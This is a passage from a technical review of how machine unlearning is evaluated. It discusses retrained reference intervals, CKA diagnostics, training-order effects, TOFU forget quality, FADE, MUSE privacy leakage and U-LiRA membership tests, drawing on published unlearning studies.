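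*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) starts all its methods from about 40% on WMDP. Under strong attacks, the score for its method, LOCUS, generally recovered more slowly than the others but still rose substantially with more training. The paper describes this recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

Matching two models' starting scores makes it fair to say that one method resists recovery better than the other. It doesn't show that either model started from the right score, because both scores could be equally unsuitable.

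### When the original is the right reference

The original model is a good upper limit for a recovery test if the tester puts it through the same test, including any lesson. Suppose a lesson raises an unlearned model from 30% to 70%, and the original scored 70% before any lesson. The unlearned model seems to have recovered 100% of what it lost. But if the same lesson raises the original to 76%, the unlearned model has recovered only 40 of 46 points, or 87%. Lynch and colleagues were right to train both Harry Potter models on the same sentences, because otherwise they would have missed the remaining difference between the models.

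The original model's score also shows whether a test can detect the knowledge. When Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model scored below the original, but the original itself did poorly. The test therefore gave little evidence about whether the forgetting carried over to other languages. Ataee and Triantafillou apply the same reasoning to neighbouring subjects that the model should still know after unlearning. The original must score well above chance on these subjects for the test to reveal any damage.

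A tester should check how well the original model answers the target questions before drawing conclusions from a low score. The original Llama-3.2-3B answers 62.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly but only 39.5% of its cybersecurity questions. Even if removal reduced the model to guessing, its cybersecurity score would fall by less than 15 points.

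## Building a retrained reference: how many models, which training order, and what to do when retraining costs too much

A tester needs retrained models to check whether a removal changed the right things. Besides cutting data from the training set, the tester has to decide which parts of the original training to copy and how many times to repeat it.

### From one retrained model to an interval

The retrained models should match the original in architecture, starting weights (or the rule for drawing them at random), order of training stages, optimiser settings and stopping rule. If the tester tunes them more carefully than the developer tuned the original, some of the difference between them will come from the tuning. Because the retrained models are trained on fewer examples, the same number of passes through the data means fewer updates to the weights. The tester can match the original's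 number of passes or its number of updates, but not both, and should report which.

The tester then removes the forget set from the training data, trains several models that differ only in their random seeds, and runs the chosen measure on each. The spread of the results gives a reference interval. An unlearned model whose score falls far outside this interval differs from the retrained models by more than they differ from each other.

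The number of retrained models needed depends on how many false alarms the tester can accept. Suppose the interval runs from the lowest of $n$ scores to the highest. One more retrained model has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of landing outside it, because each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the lowest score, and equally likely to have the highest. A perfectly unlearned model would therefore fail a third of the time with five reference models, 18% of the time with ten, and 5% of the time with 39. Few testers can afford to retrain 39 models. With five or ten, a score just outside the interval is weak evidence that unlearning failed, while a score far outside it is much stronger evidence.

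One retrained model is also worth holding back as a positive control. The tester leaves it out of the interval and tests it as if it were an unlearned model. It should pass, because it never saw the forget set. If it fails, the interval may be too narrow or the measure too erratic, and a failure by the unlearned model means little. The original model is the negative control, since it should fail.

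### Ten retrained image classifiers

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, followed this procedure with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was the entire airplane class, 5,000 pictures. They trained ten models on the other nine classes to build the interval and held out one more as the control.

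Their six diagnostics all use the list of numbers that the network's last internal layer passes to its output layer. The main one is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same images in the same way. Let $X$ hold one model's internal states, with a row for each image, and let $Y$ hold the other model's, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

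Each entry of $XX^{\top}$ measures how similar one model's states are for a pair of images. The numerator multiplies the two models' similarity tables entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator scales the sum so that CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional. The individual numbers in the states don't have to match, which matters because two training runs can store the same information in different places.

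Suppose two models each give a single number to each of three images. If the first model gives 1, 0 and −1 and the second gives −3, 0 and 3, their CKA is 1, because both put the second image halfway between the others. If the second model gives 1, −1 and 0 instead, their CKA is 0.25.

Yong and colleagues calculated CKA separately for airplanes and for retained images. Removal and retraining each shift the average internal state of a set of images away from where it was in the original model, and two more diagnostics compare the directions of these shifts. The cosine between the shifts is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the last two diagnostics, the researchers split each airplane's internal state into the part along the direction of retraining's shift and the rest, and calculated CKA for each part.

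Ten models make 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because one odd model affects nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap that resamples whole models. They drew ten models from the ten with replacement, built an interval from the pairs, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the model being tested fell outside the interval in at least 95% of the resamples, they counted it as detectably different from retraining. If it fell outside in 5% or less, the verdict was "no signature", and anything in between was inconclusive. A "no signature" verdict doesn't certify that the model has forgotten.

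The table gives the four diagnostics with published values as well as verdicts. SCRUB trains a model to forget the chosen data while imitating the original model on the rest. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening), which also appeared in the backdoor experiments, weakens the weights most important to the forget set. POUR-P changes only the last internal layer.

| Diagnostic | Interval from retrained models | Held-out retrained model | SCRUB | SSD | POUR-P |
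|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, airplanes | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.517 | 0.603 | 0.627 |
| CKA, retained images | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.819 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| Direction of change, airplanes | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.816 |
| Direction of change, retained images | 0.439 to 0.654 | 0.543 | −0.280 | −0.336 | 0.401 |

SCRUB, SSD and POUR-P all reduced accuracy on airplanes to 0%, the same as retraining, and kept accuracy on the other classes above 97%. They succeeded by accuracy, but SCRUB and SSD failed all six diagnostics, and POUR-P failed four and was inconclusive on the two for retained images. The held-out retrained model passed five and was inconclusive on the direction of change for airplanes, because its score fell outside the interval in 18% of the resamples. So even a model retrained without the forgotten class can get an inconclusive result when its score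 is near the edge of the interval.

This is strong evidence that none of the three methods reproduces retraining in this setting, but weaker evidence that the models still know about airplanes, which Yong and colleagues examined separately with probes and relearning tests. On airplanes, SCRUB's CKA with the retrained models is lower than the original model's 0.580. SCRUB changed the model a lot without bringing it closer to the retrained models on this measure, and some of the mismatch may come from damage to the model.

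The original model has forgotten nothing, yet its CKA on retained images is 0.916, which is inside the interval. POUR-P's score of 0.915 on the same measure therefore doesn't show that it succeeded.

The ten training runs took just under one hour on a single A100 graphics processor, and the same ten models were used to judge seven removal methods. A different forget set would need ten new models. The models started from weights already trained on another set of photographs, CIFAR-100, so the interval describes repeated training from that start and might be wider with random starting weights. Yong and colleagues found similar mismatches with larger datasets and other networks, but there they compared against only one retrained model and treat the results as qualitative.

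### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text first, then on how to follow instructions, then on when to refuse. To define a retrained reference for such a model, the tester must specify the order of the stages as well as the retain set. If nobody recorded the original order, there are several candidate references and no obvious way to choose between them.

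Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that training order also creates a problem for *local* removal methods, which use only gradients calculated on the forget set. They prove it for gradient ascent on linear models with more weights than the data can pin down. Let $X_U$ hold the $k$ forget examples, $y_U$ their correct answers, and $\eta$ the step size. Gradient ascent changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase the squared error on these examples:

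$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}\left(X_U\theta_{t-1} - y_U\right)$$

Now take two models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between their weights after $t$ steps of removal. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y_U$ and leaves

$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$$

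Each step stretches the part of the difference that lies along the forget examples and leaves the rest alone. With a single weight and $M = 0.1$, the difference grows by 10% a step and is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The theorem carries this over to predictions. If $d_t$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, then once $t$ is large enough,

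$$d_t \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here $P\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial difference along the forget examples, and $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that don't change during the removal. If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they would be within $4\varepsilon$ of each other. Once $d_t$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them is more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model.

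The exponential growth comes partly from the setting. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, so running it long enough will ruin the model. Yu and colleagues therefore checked whether models also diverge during a short removal. They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages stayed in the same order. They then removed the refusals with one pass of gradient ascent or of a related method, NPO or SimNPO.

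Retraining without the refusals follows the same recipe for all four training orders, so all four versions of a model had the same target. But after gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied across the four orders by 24 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and by 28 for Qwen2.5-14B. Some models that gave nearly identical predictions before gradient ascent diverged within a few steps.

Refusals were usually slowest to remove when the model had learned them last. In the published scores, this held for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

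Training order also affected how broadly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, in six orders. They then removed one of the two unsafe wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely, and in the other two, both did.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during the original training, or methods with formal guarantees that rest on stronger assumptions. This is a large gap because many removal methods for language models train on retained data to limit the damage. Doing so could make models with different training histories converge, though Yu and colleagues doubt that it scales well.

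The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the main results list one value for each order with no spread over random seeds, so part of the variation may be luck. The researchers also did not set out to find which order ends closest to a retrained model. A removal method that works on an original model with one training history may not work on an original with another, so testers have good reason to try it on several.

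### What the final weights cannot prove

A developer might try to prove unlearning by showing that training on the retain set could have produced the unlearned model's weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why this proves very little. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Someone could therefore edit the record of the original training, replacing every batch that contained a deleted example with one that doesn't and that gives almost the same update. The edited record would lead to the same final weights without using the deleted data, so the original model would pass the test unchanged.

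Larger batches make this easier. If the gradients of single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $b$ of them differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. Two large batches drawn from the same source therefore tend to give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues tried the swap on individual training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the updated weights differed from the recorded ones by an absolute difference of about $10^{-6}$.

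They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so someone has to audit the procedure itself. The argument is convincing against any test that checks only whether the retain set *could* have led to these weights. It is weaker against a reference interval, which describes what a fixed recipe usually produces when nobody hand-picks the batches. Still, falling inside the interval shows only that a model resembles retrained models on the chosen measures, not how it was trained.

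An auditor with the full training record can check for swapped batches by rerunning training steps. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that the known ways of swapping batches leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise. They suspect that finding an exact substitute batch made of valid images may be computationally infeasible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) provides a cryptographic framework for verifying the unlearning process, including defences against two kinds of batch swapping. Neither approach helps a tester who has only the finished model.

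### When retraining costs too much

Fully retraining a large language model even once usually costs too much. The alternatives depend a good deal on when the forget set entered the training. If it was added only during a late fine-tuning stage, the tester can go back to the model saved before that stage and repeat the stage without the forget set, as Yong and colleagues suggest. This gives a genuine retrained reference for claims about the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues made TOFU's retrained model this way.

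Invented facts become a substitute when a tester uses them to predict how well a method will remove something the model learned in its main training. This assumes that facts from one small, recent dataset can be removed in the same way as older knowledge that many documents repeat. The results on training order give a reason to doubt that. In a simple TOFU experiment, the model learns about the invented authors last, and Yu and colleagues usually found removal slowest for what was learned last. A developer who sets the strength of a removal using such recent facts might set it too high for older ones. That finding concerned refusals, so it may not hold for facts, but a tester can check by training the model on other material between teaching the facts and removing them.

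Another option is to run the whole experiment on a smaller model, with its own original, unlearned and retrained versions. This assumes that the removal method works equally well at both sizes, which can be far from true. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB left ResNet-18 with 0.4% accuracy on the forgotten class but left the larger ResNet-50 with 67.8%, although retraining brought both to 0%. Yong and colleagues used the same SCRUB settings for both networks, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap. But a developer who carried the settings over from the small model would have wrongly expected the larger one to forget the class.

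A third group of substitutes uses data that the original model never saw. A retrained model has never seen the forget set, so it should treat that set much like any other new data. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) builds a removal method on this idea. It averages the original model's predictions on a batch of held-out images with the same mix of classes as a batch from the forget set, then trains the model to give that average on the forgotten images. A tester can use the same reasoning to estimate how a retrained model would score.

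The estimate works best when the forget set is a small random sample. The table compares the original model's accuracy on test images with retrained models' accuracy on the forget set, for the Swin-T image classifier and a dataset with 200 classes.

| Share of training images removed | Original model on unseen test images | Retrained models on the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
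| 10% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 61.2% | 48.3% |

The stand-in is almost exact when 1% of the data is removed, but it is 13 points too high when 50% is removed, because a model retrained on half as much data is worse at everything. A tester who relied on it at 50% would mistake a correctly unlearned model for a damaged one.

The stand-in is also better for averages than for single examples. Mirlach and colleagues found that the original and retrained models' predictions disagreed 1.3 to 4 times as much on forgotten images as on held-out ones. When they averaged predictions over batches of 128 held-out images, only about 3% to 11% of the disagreement on those images remained, less than the variation from drawing a different batch. So the original model can supply a reasonable average target even if it doesn't reliably predict how a retrained model would respond to a particular image.

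The approach fails when the forget set is a whole class. The original model will recognise a new picture of an airplane, while a model retrained without airplanes has never learned to use that label. Mirlach and colleagues found that averaging did not remove the difference in this case. The same problem is likely when the forget set is a body of knowledge, because the original model can use what it knows about a subject to answer new questions about it. The method also needs held-out data from the same source as the training data. If a developer has used held-out predictions as the training target, a close match to them is poor evidence of forgetting, because the model was trained to produce that match.

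Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, avoid estimating the retrained model's scores at all. They assume that images used together in training leave a shared trace in the model, so that its internal states for them are statistically dependent. To look for this trace, they split a group of forgotten images into two halves and apply a standard measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

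$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in each half, $K$ and $L$ are tables of similarities between the model's states within each half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. A value near zero means little dependence. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The same procedure is repeated for a group known to have been in the training data and a group known not to have been. The model passes if the forgotten images' distribution is closer to the unseen group's than to the training group's.

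The test needs large groups. Zhang and colleagues used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well it told seen from unseen groups in retrained models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the data removed, F1 was 0.88 with groups of 400 images and 0.97 with groups of 2,000. For a simpler network trained on photographs of house numbers, the scores were only 0.50 and 0.73. The score also depends on how long the model has trained. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.59 at 10% of training to 1.00 at 80%.

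Even retrained models don't always pass. With groups of 1,000 forgotten images, they passed 87% of the time when the test used their outputs and 94% when it used their last internal layer. A removal method called Unroll passed only 3% and 4% of the time, although a standard membership attack had rated it about the same as retraining. That gap is too large to be explained by the test sometimes failing retrained models. Another method, Sparsity, passed about 50% of the time, but the test was also poor at recognising groups whose status was known on that model (F1 of about 0.6). A tester should therefore run the test on known groups first and ignore its result if it can't tell them apart.

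Zhang and colleagues warn that the test may also respond to general deterioration, since a damaged model can lose the trace of its training data without any targeted removal. The result also depends on the choice of known groups and similarity function. The test needs hundreds of comparable examples, so it suits the deletion of a large random sample much better than one person's request to remove a dozen records.

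## Measuring distance between outputs: logits, likelihoods and membership tests

Once a tester has a retrained model, its output is the easiest thing to compare, because doing so requires no further training and no decision about which internal layer to examine.

### Logit distance and KL divergence

Suppose a model learned from a single record that an invented author was born in Lagos, and a developer then removes the record. A question about the birthplace has three possible answers: Lagos, Lima and Oslo. A model retrained without the record rates Lima somewhat more likely than the others because of the author's surname. The unlearned model gives Oslo almost all the probability, because the removal lowered the probability of Lagos and most of it moved to Oslo. The table gives invented logits, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

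| Answer | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos (recorded) | 2 (90.9%) | 0 (24.5%) | −3 (0.2%) |
| Lima | −1 (4.5%) | 1 (66.5%) | 0 (4.7%) |
| Oslo | −1 (4.5%) | −1 (9.0%) | 3 (95.0%) |

The logit distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their logits. The unlearned model is √(25+1+16), or 6.5, from the original and √(9+1+16), or 5.1, from the retrained model. The original and retrained models are only 2.8 apart. Adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a tester should subtract each model's average logit before calculating the distance. In this example the averages are already zero.

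The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the probabilities instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P$ is the set of probabilities from the reference model, and $Q$ is the set from the model under test. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and large when $Q$ gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under $P$. The unlearned model's divergence is 5.3 from the original model and 2.7 from the retrained model. The original model's divergence from the retrained model is 1.5.

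The retrained model still gives Lagos about a one-in-four chance, so the removal went too far and left the model further from the retrained one than the original was. A tester who compared only with the original would miss this, seeing just a large change and a recorded answer whose probability is almost zero. The direction of the comparison also matters, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result from 2.7 to 2.1.

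Averaging over many examples can hide a failure on the forget set. *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) averages the divergence between retrained and unlearned classifiers over the whole dataset. If 1% of the examples had a divergence of 2.7 and the rest had 0.01, that average would be below 0.04. Reporting the forget set's divergence separately is safer.

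Two individual models can also differ because of their random seeds. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) therefore compares 100 retrained image classifiers with 100 unlearned ones. For each image, it collects every model's margin, which measures how far the score for the correct class exceeds the others. It then sorts each set of margins into a histogram and calculates the KL divergence between the two histograms. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) uses the same measure, called KLoM, to evaluate gradient ascent. Retraining 100 models for each forget set is practical for small classifiers but not for large language models.

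### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU needs only one retrained model, because its statistical test draws on many questions instead of many training runs. It begins with the *truth ratio*, which compares how likely a model finds wrong and right answers. One question asks what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in a similar form. For a question $q$,

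$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of words or word fragments in an answer. The exponents stop long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the paraphrase scores 0.60 and the wrong answers average 0.12, the ratio is 0.2. A model that doesn't know the genre might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training on one exact wording can inflate the probability of that wording.

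The tester calculates the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* then compares the two sets of ratios. Let $F_u(r)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $r$, and $F_r(r)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_r\,\lvert F_u(r)-F_r(r)\rvert$$

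If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 50% of the retrained model's are, the gap at that point is 0.20. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of getting a $D$ at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. Many papers report its base-10 logarithm, so the best score is 0 and lower scores are worse.

The test can detect missing training data. Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without a tenth of them, and the p-value on questions about the omitted authors was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. When they compared two different language models trained on the same 90% of the data, the p-value on questions from that data was 0.90.

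But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and whether it finds one depends on the number of questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions and its largest has 400. With 40 questions, a gap of $D = 0.20$ gives a p-value of about 0.40 (logarithm −0.4), which looks like excellent forgetting. With 400, the same gap gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷ (logarithm −6.7), which looks like failure. Forget quality is therefore not comparable across forget sets of different sizes, and a tester should also report $D$.

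A damaged model can also score well on forget quality. None of the four removal methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On larger sets, some models reached high forget quality but had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish may favour right answers no more than a model without the knowledge does, so their truth ratios can be similar. Researchers still use forget quality, for example in *TULIP* (2026).

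### Changing the reference answers

Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on which answers are scored. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove TOFU's smallest forget set from Llama-3.1-8B. When they scored paraphrased answers, log forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. When they scored the original answers instead, the unlearned model's log forget quality fell to −31.05.

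The paraphrases had become about as unlikely under the unlearned model as under the retrained one, but the exact wording from training was still very likely. In the examples Cho and colleagues show, the unlearned model repeated word for word the answers it was meant to forget, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so a tester who required at least 0.05 would have rejected this model anyway. The danger is treating an improved score as partial forgetting. The −31.05 is puzzling, because an exact test with 40 questions per model can't give a logarithm below about −22.7. Cho and colleagues may have pooled several runs or calculated it differently. The repeated answers are stronger evidence than the scores.

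Looking only at a model's most likely answer can also mislead. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues sampled $k$ answers to each question and measured how likely the forgotten content was to appear among them. Almost all the removal methods they tested leaked under ordinary sampling, even when the most likely answers suggested that removal had worked. This measure also needs a reference. In the three-answer example, the retrained model never saw the record but outputs Lagos 24.5% of the time, so it has a 94% chance of producing the right city at least once in ten samples.

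### FADE: comparing whole sets of answers

Cho and colleagues avoid choosing answers in advance by letting both models generate them. Their measure, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), adds the KL divergences in both directions. For a prompt $c$, let $p_r$ be the retrained model's probabilities and $p_u$ the unlearned model's:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r(\cdot\mid c)}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u(\cdot\mid c)}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

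The first term is large when the unlearned model gives low probability to answers the retrained model tends to produce, and the second is large when the models' roles are reversed. In the three-answer example, FADE is 4.8 for the unlearned model and 2.6 for the original. Real answers are sentences, too many to list, so Cho and colleagues sample 100 per question. They also calculate FADE between models retrained with three different seeds, which gives a baseline that even a perfect removal could not be expected to score below.

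On TOFU, none of the five removal methods brought FADE down to the baseline. For two preference-based methods, DPO and NPO, it often levelled off far above the baseline. For gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on retained data, FADE rose during removal, so these models ended further from the retrained model than they began. IHL had near-perfect forget quality on the largest forget set, but its FADE score still didn't reach the baseline.

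The generated answers show where the distance comes from. When asked what an invented author's father did for a living, a retrained model gave plausible jobs. It assigned "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, while the model unlearned with DPO assigned the same answer a probability of about one in two million. One of the DPO model's most likely answers was a refusal, which was extremely unlikely under the retrained model. The model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives".

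Cho and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed painting styles from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The usual score is the share of images that a separate classifier no longer recognises as the removed style. The figures below are for Van Gogh's style.

| Model | Images not recognised as Van Gogh | FADE from a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
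| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

All four methods moved the model away from the retrained one, and the same happened with Monet and Picasso. When asked for a Van Gogh, retrained models consistently produced the same wrong style, whereas EDiff and ESD produced images with hardly any style. Someone who noticed this could work out which painter the developer had removed.

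This is good evidence that the methods don't reproduce retraining, but a high FADE doesn't show that the model still has the knowledge it was meant to forget. A model that refuses, produces nonsense or gives a wrong answer high probability also gets a high FADE. The image figures are less certain than the text figures, because the researchers had to approximate the probability of an image from the generator's denoising errors.

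### Membership tests and MUSE's privacy-leakage score

Membership inference attacks, which try to identify training examples, work because models usually predict text they were trained on better than similar new text. A low prediction error on a passage therefore suggests that the model was trained on it. To test removal, the attacker tries to distinguish the examples the model was meant to forget from examples that were never in the training data.

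Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, turn this into a score. They take a set of forgotten news articles and a held-out set of similar articles that no model in the experiment was trained on. An attack called Min-K% Prob measures how unfamiliar each article looks to the model. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is then the probability that a random forgotten article looks less familiar than a random held-out one. If the two sets look the same, the AUC is 0.5. The score compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

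$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The retrained model's AUC was 0.47 rather than exactly 0.5. Forgotten and held-out texts can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to training, and comparing with the retrained model allows for this. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.94 would score +100%, and one with 0.235 would score −50%. The table shows some of the results for news articles. The two middle columns give the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, out of 100.

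| Model | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained articles | 31.0 | 27.3 | +108.1% |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changing predictions on retained articles | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% |

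A score of −96.1% means that the forgotten articles are still familiar to the model. The AUC is about 0.02, so an attacker shown one forgotten and one held-out article could identify the forgotten one 98% of the time by picking the more familiar article. At +108.1%, the AUC is about 0.98. The forgotten articles are now less familiar to the model than articles it never saw, so an attacker could identify them equally often by picking the less familiar article. Too little familiarity relative to the reference is therefore as much of a privacy failure as too much. The second model has this leak even though its answers about the forgotten articles score almost the same as the retrained model's.

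Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score of the eight methods tested, but the model could no longer answer any questions, even about the retained articles. The privacy score means little without also testing what else the model can do. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that Min-K% Prob is sensitive to how testers split the data and can vary a lot between random samples, so small differences in the score are unreliable.

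Even when records are deleted exactly, an attacker who has both the old and new models can detect the deletion by comparing them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small models, the attack reached an AUC of 0.953 for batches of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for single deletions. An attacker who saw only the new model did no better than chance.

### Why averages hide differences between examples

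The MUSE score applies one standard of familiarity to all the articles. If a removal goes too far on some examples and not far enough on others, the errors can cancel out in the score.

Suppose we measure a classifier's confidence on two forgotten images by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class. Retrained models average 1 on the first image and 3 on the second, while unlearned models average 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Scores for each image are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who pools the images sees the same mixture of scores from both kinds of model, and can only guess which kind produced a given score. An attacker who treats each image separately can set a threshold at 2 and be right 84% of the time.

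Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a test on this principle, called U-LiRA. For each example, the tester trains many models with it and applies the removal, then trains many others without it. The tester fits a normal curve to the confidence scores from each group. If the model under test has confidence $o$ on the example, the estimated probability that the example was once in its training data is

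$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the normal curve, $u$ marks the models that forgot the example and $r$ those that never had it. A perfect removal would give one half for every example.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and applied each removal method to 40 forget sets per classifier, or 10,240 removals per method. Before any removal, both U-LiRA and a simpler pooled attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest methods, SCRUB and Sparsity, the pooled attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like nearly complete protection. U-LiRA was generally more accurate, and it revealed that some forgotten images had become safer and others more exposed. Both methods also increased leakage for more than half of the images that were meant to be kept.

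The later paper *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) questions U-LiRA's use of the retrained model, because a removal can change how a model responds even to images it was never trained on. An unlearned model's response to a never-seen image may therefore differ from a retrained model's. To measure privacy against an attacker who has only the unlearned model, the paper compares models that forgot an image with models that were never trained on it but had other images removed. It keeps retrained models as the reference for measuring how well a removal imitates retraining.

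They also test vulnerable images, which were already easy to recognise with an ordinary membership attack, because randomly chosen images are mostly well protected. With the attacker allowed to wrongly flag 1% of never-trained images, their version of U-LiRA caught 1.1% of the images forgotten by SCRUB when these were chosen at random from one class, and 8.6% when they were vulnerable ones. The table shows the results of the full test on vulnerable images, where guessing would give 50% accuracy and catch 1%.

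| Method | Telling forgotten images from never-trained ones | Telling unlearned models from retrained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 54.4% accuracy, 1.4% caught | 81.1% accuracy, 23.3% caught |
| SCRUB | 65.5% accuracy, 11.8% caught | 67.4% accuracy, 8.8% caught |

Sparsity hides fairly well which images the model has forgotten, but it is easier to distinguish from retraining than the other method is. A developer who has promised privacy might reasonably prefer it, unless they have also promised a close match to retraining.

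Averages over the retained data can be just as misleading. After Sparsity, accuracy on all the retained images was 94.8%, not far below the retrained model's 99.8%. But the method had damaged the model's memory of unusual images it was supposed to keep. Accuracy on the vulnerable retained images was only 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model.

Per-example tests take a lot of compute. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 models for their image experiments, far fewer than Hayes and colleagues used but still more than most developers could afford to train for a large language model. A pooled test takes less compute, and a failure is still informative, but a pass is weak evidence that every person in the forget set is protected.

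### Why matching outputs cannot prove removal

The results of all these tests depend on which inputs the tester tries. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in one dataset, the unlearned model still recognised altered copies that the retrained model got wrong. A tester could add altered copies to the test, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove with a simple construction that even a match on every possible input would not show that the knowledge is gone.

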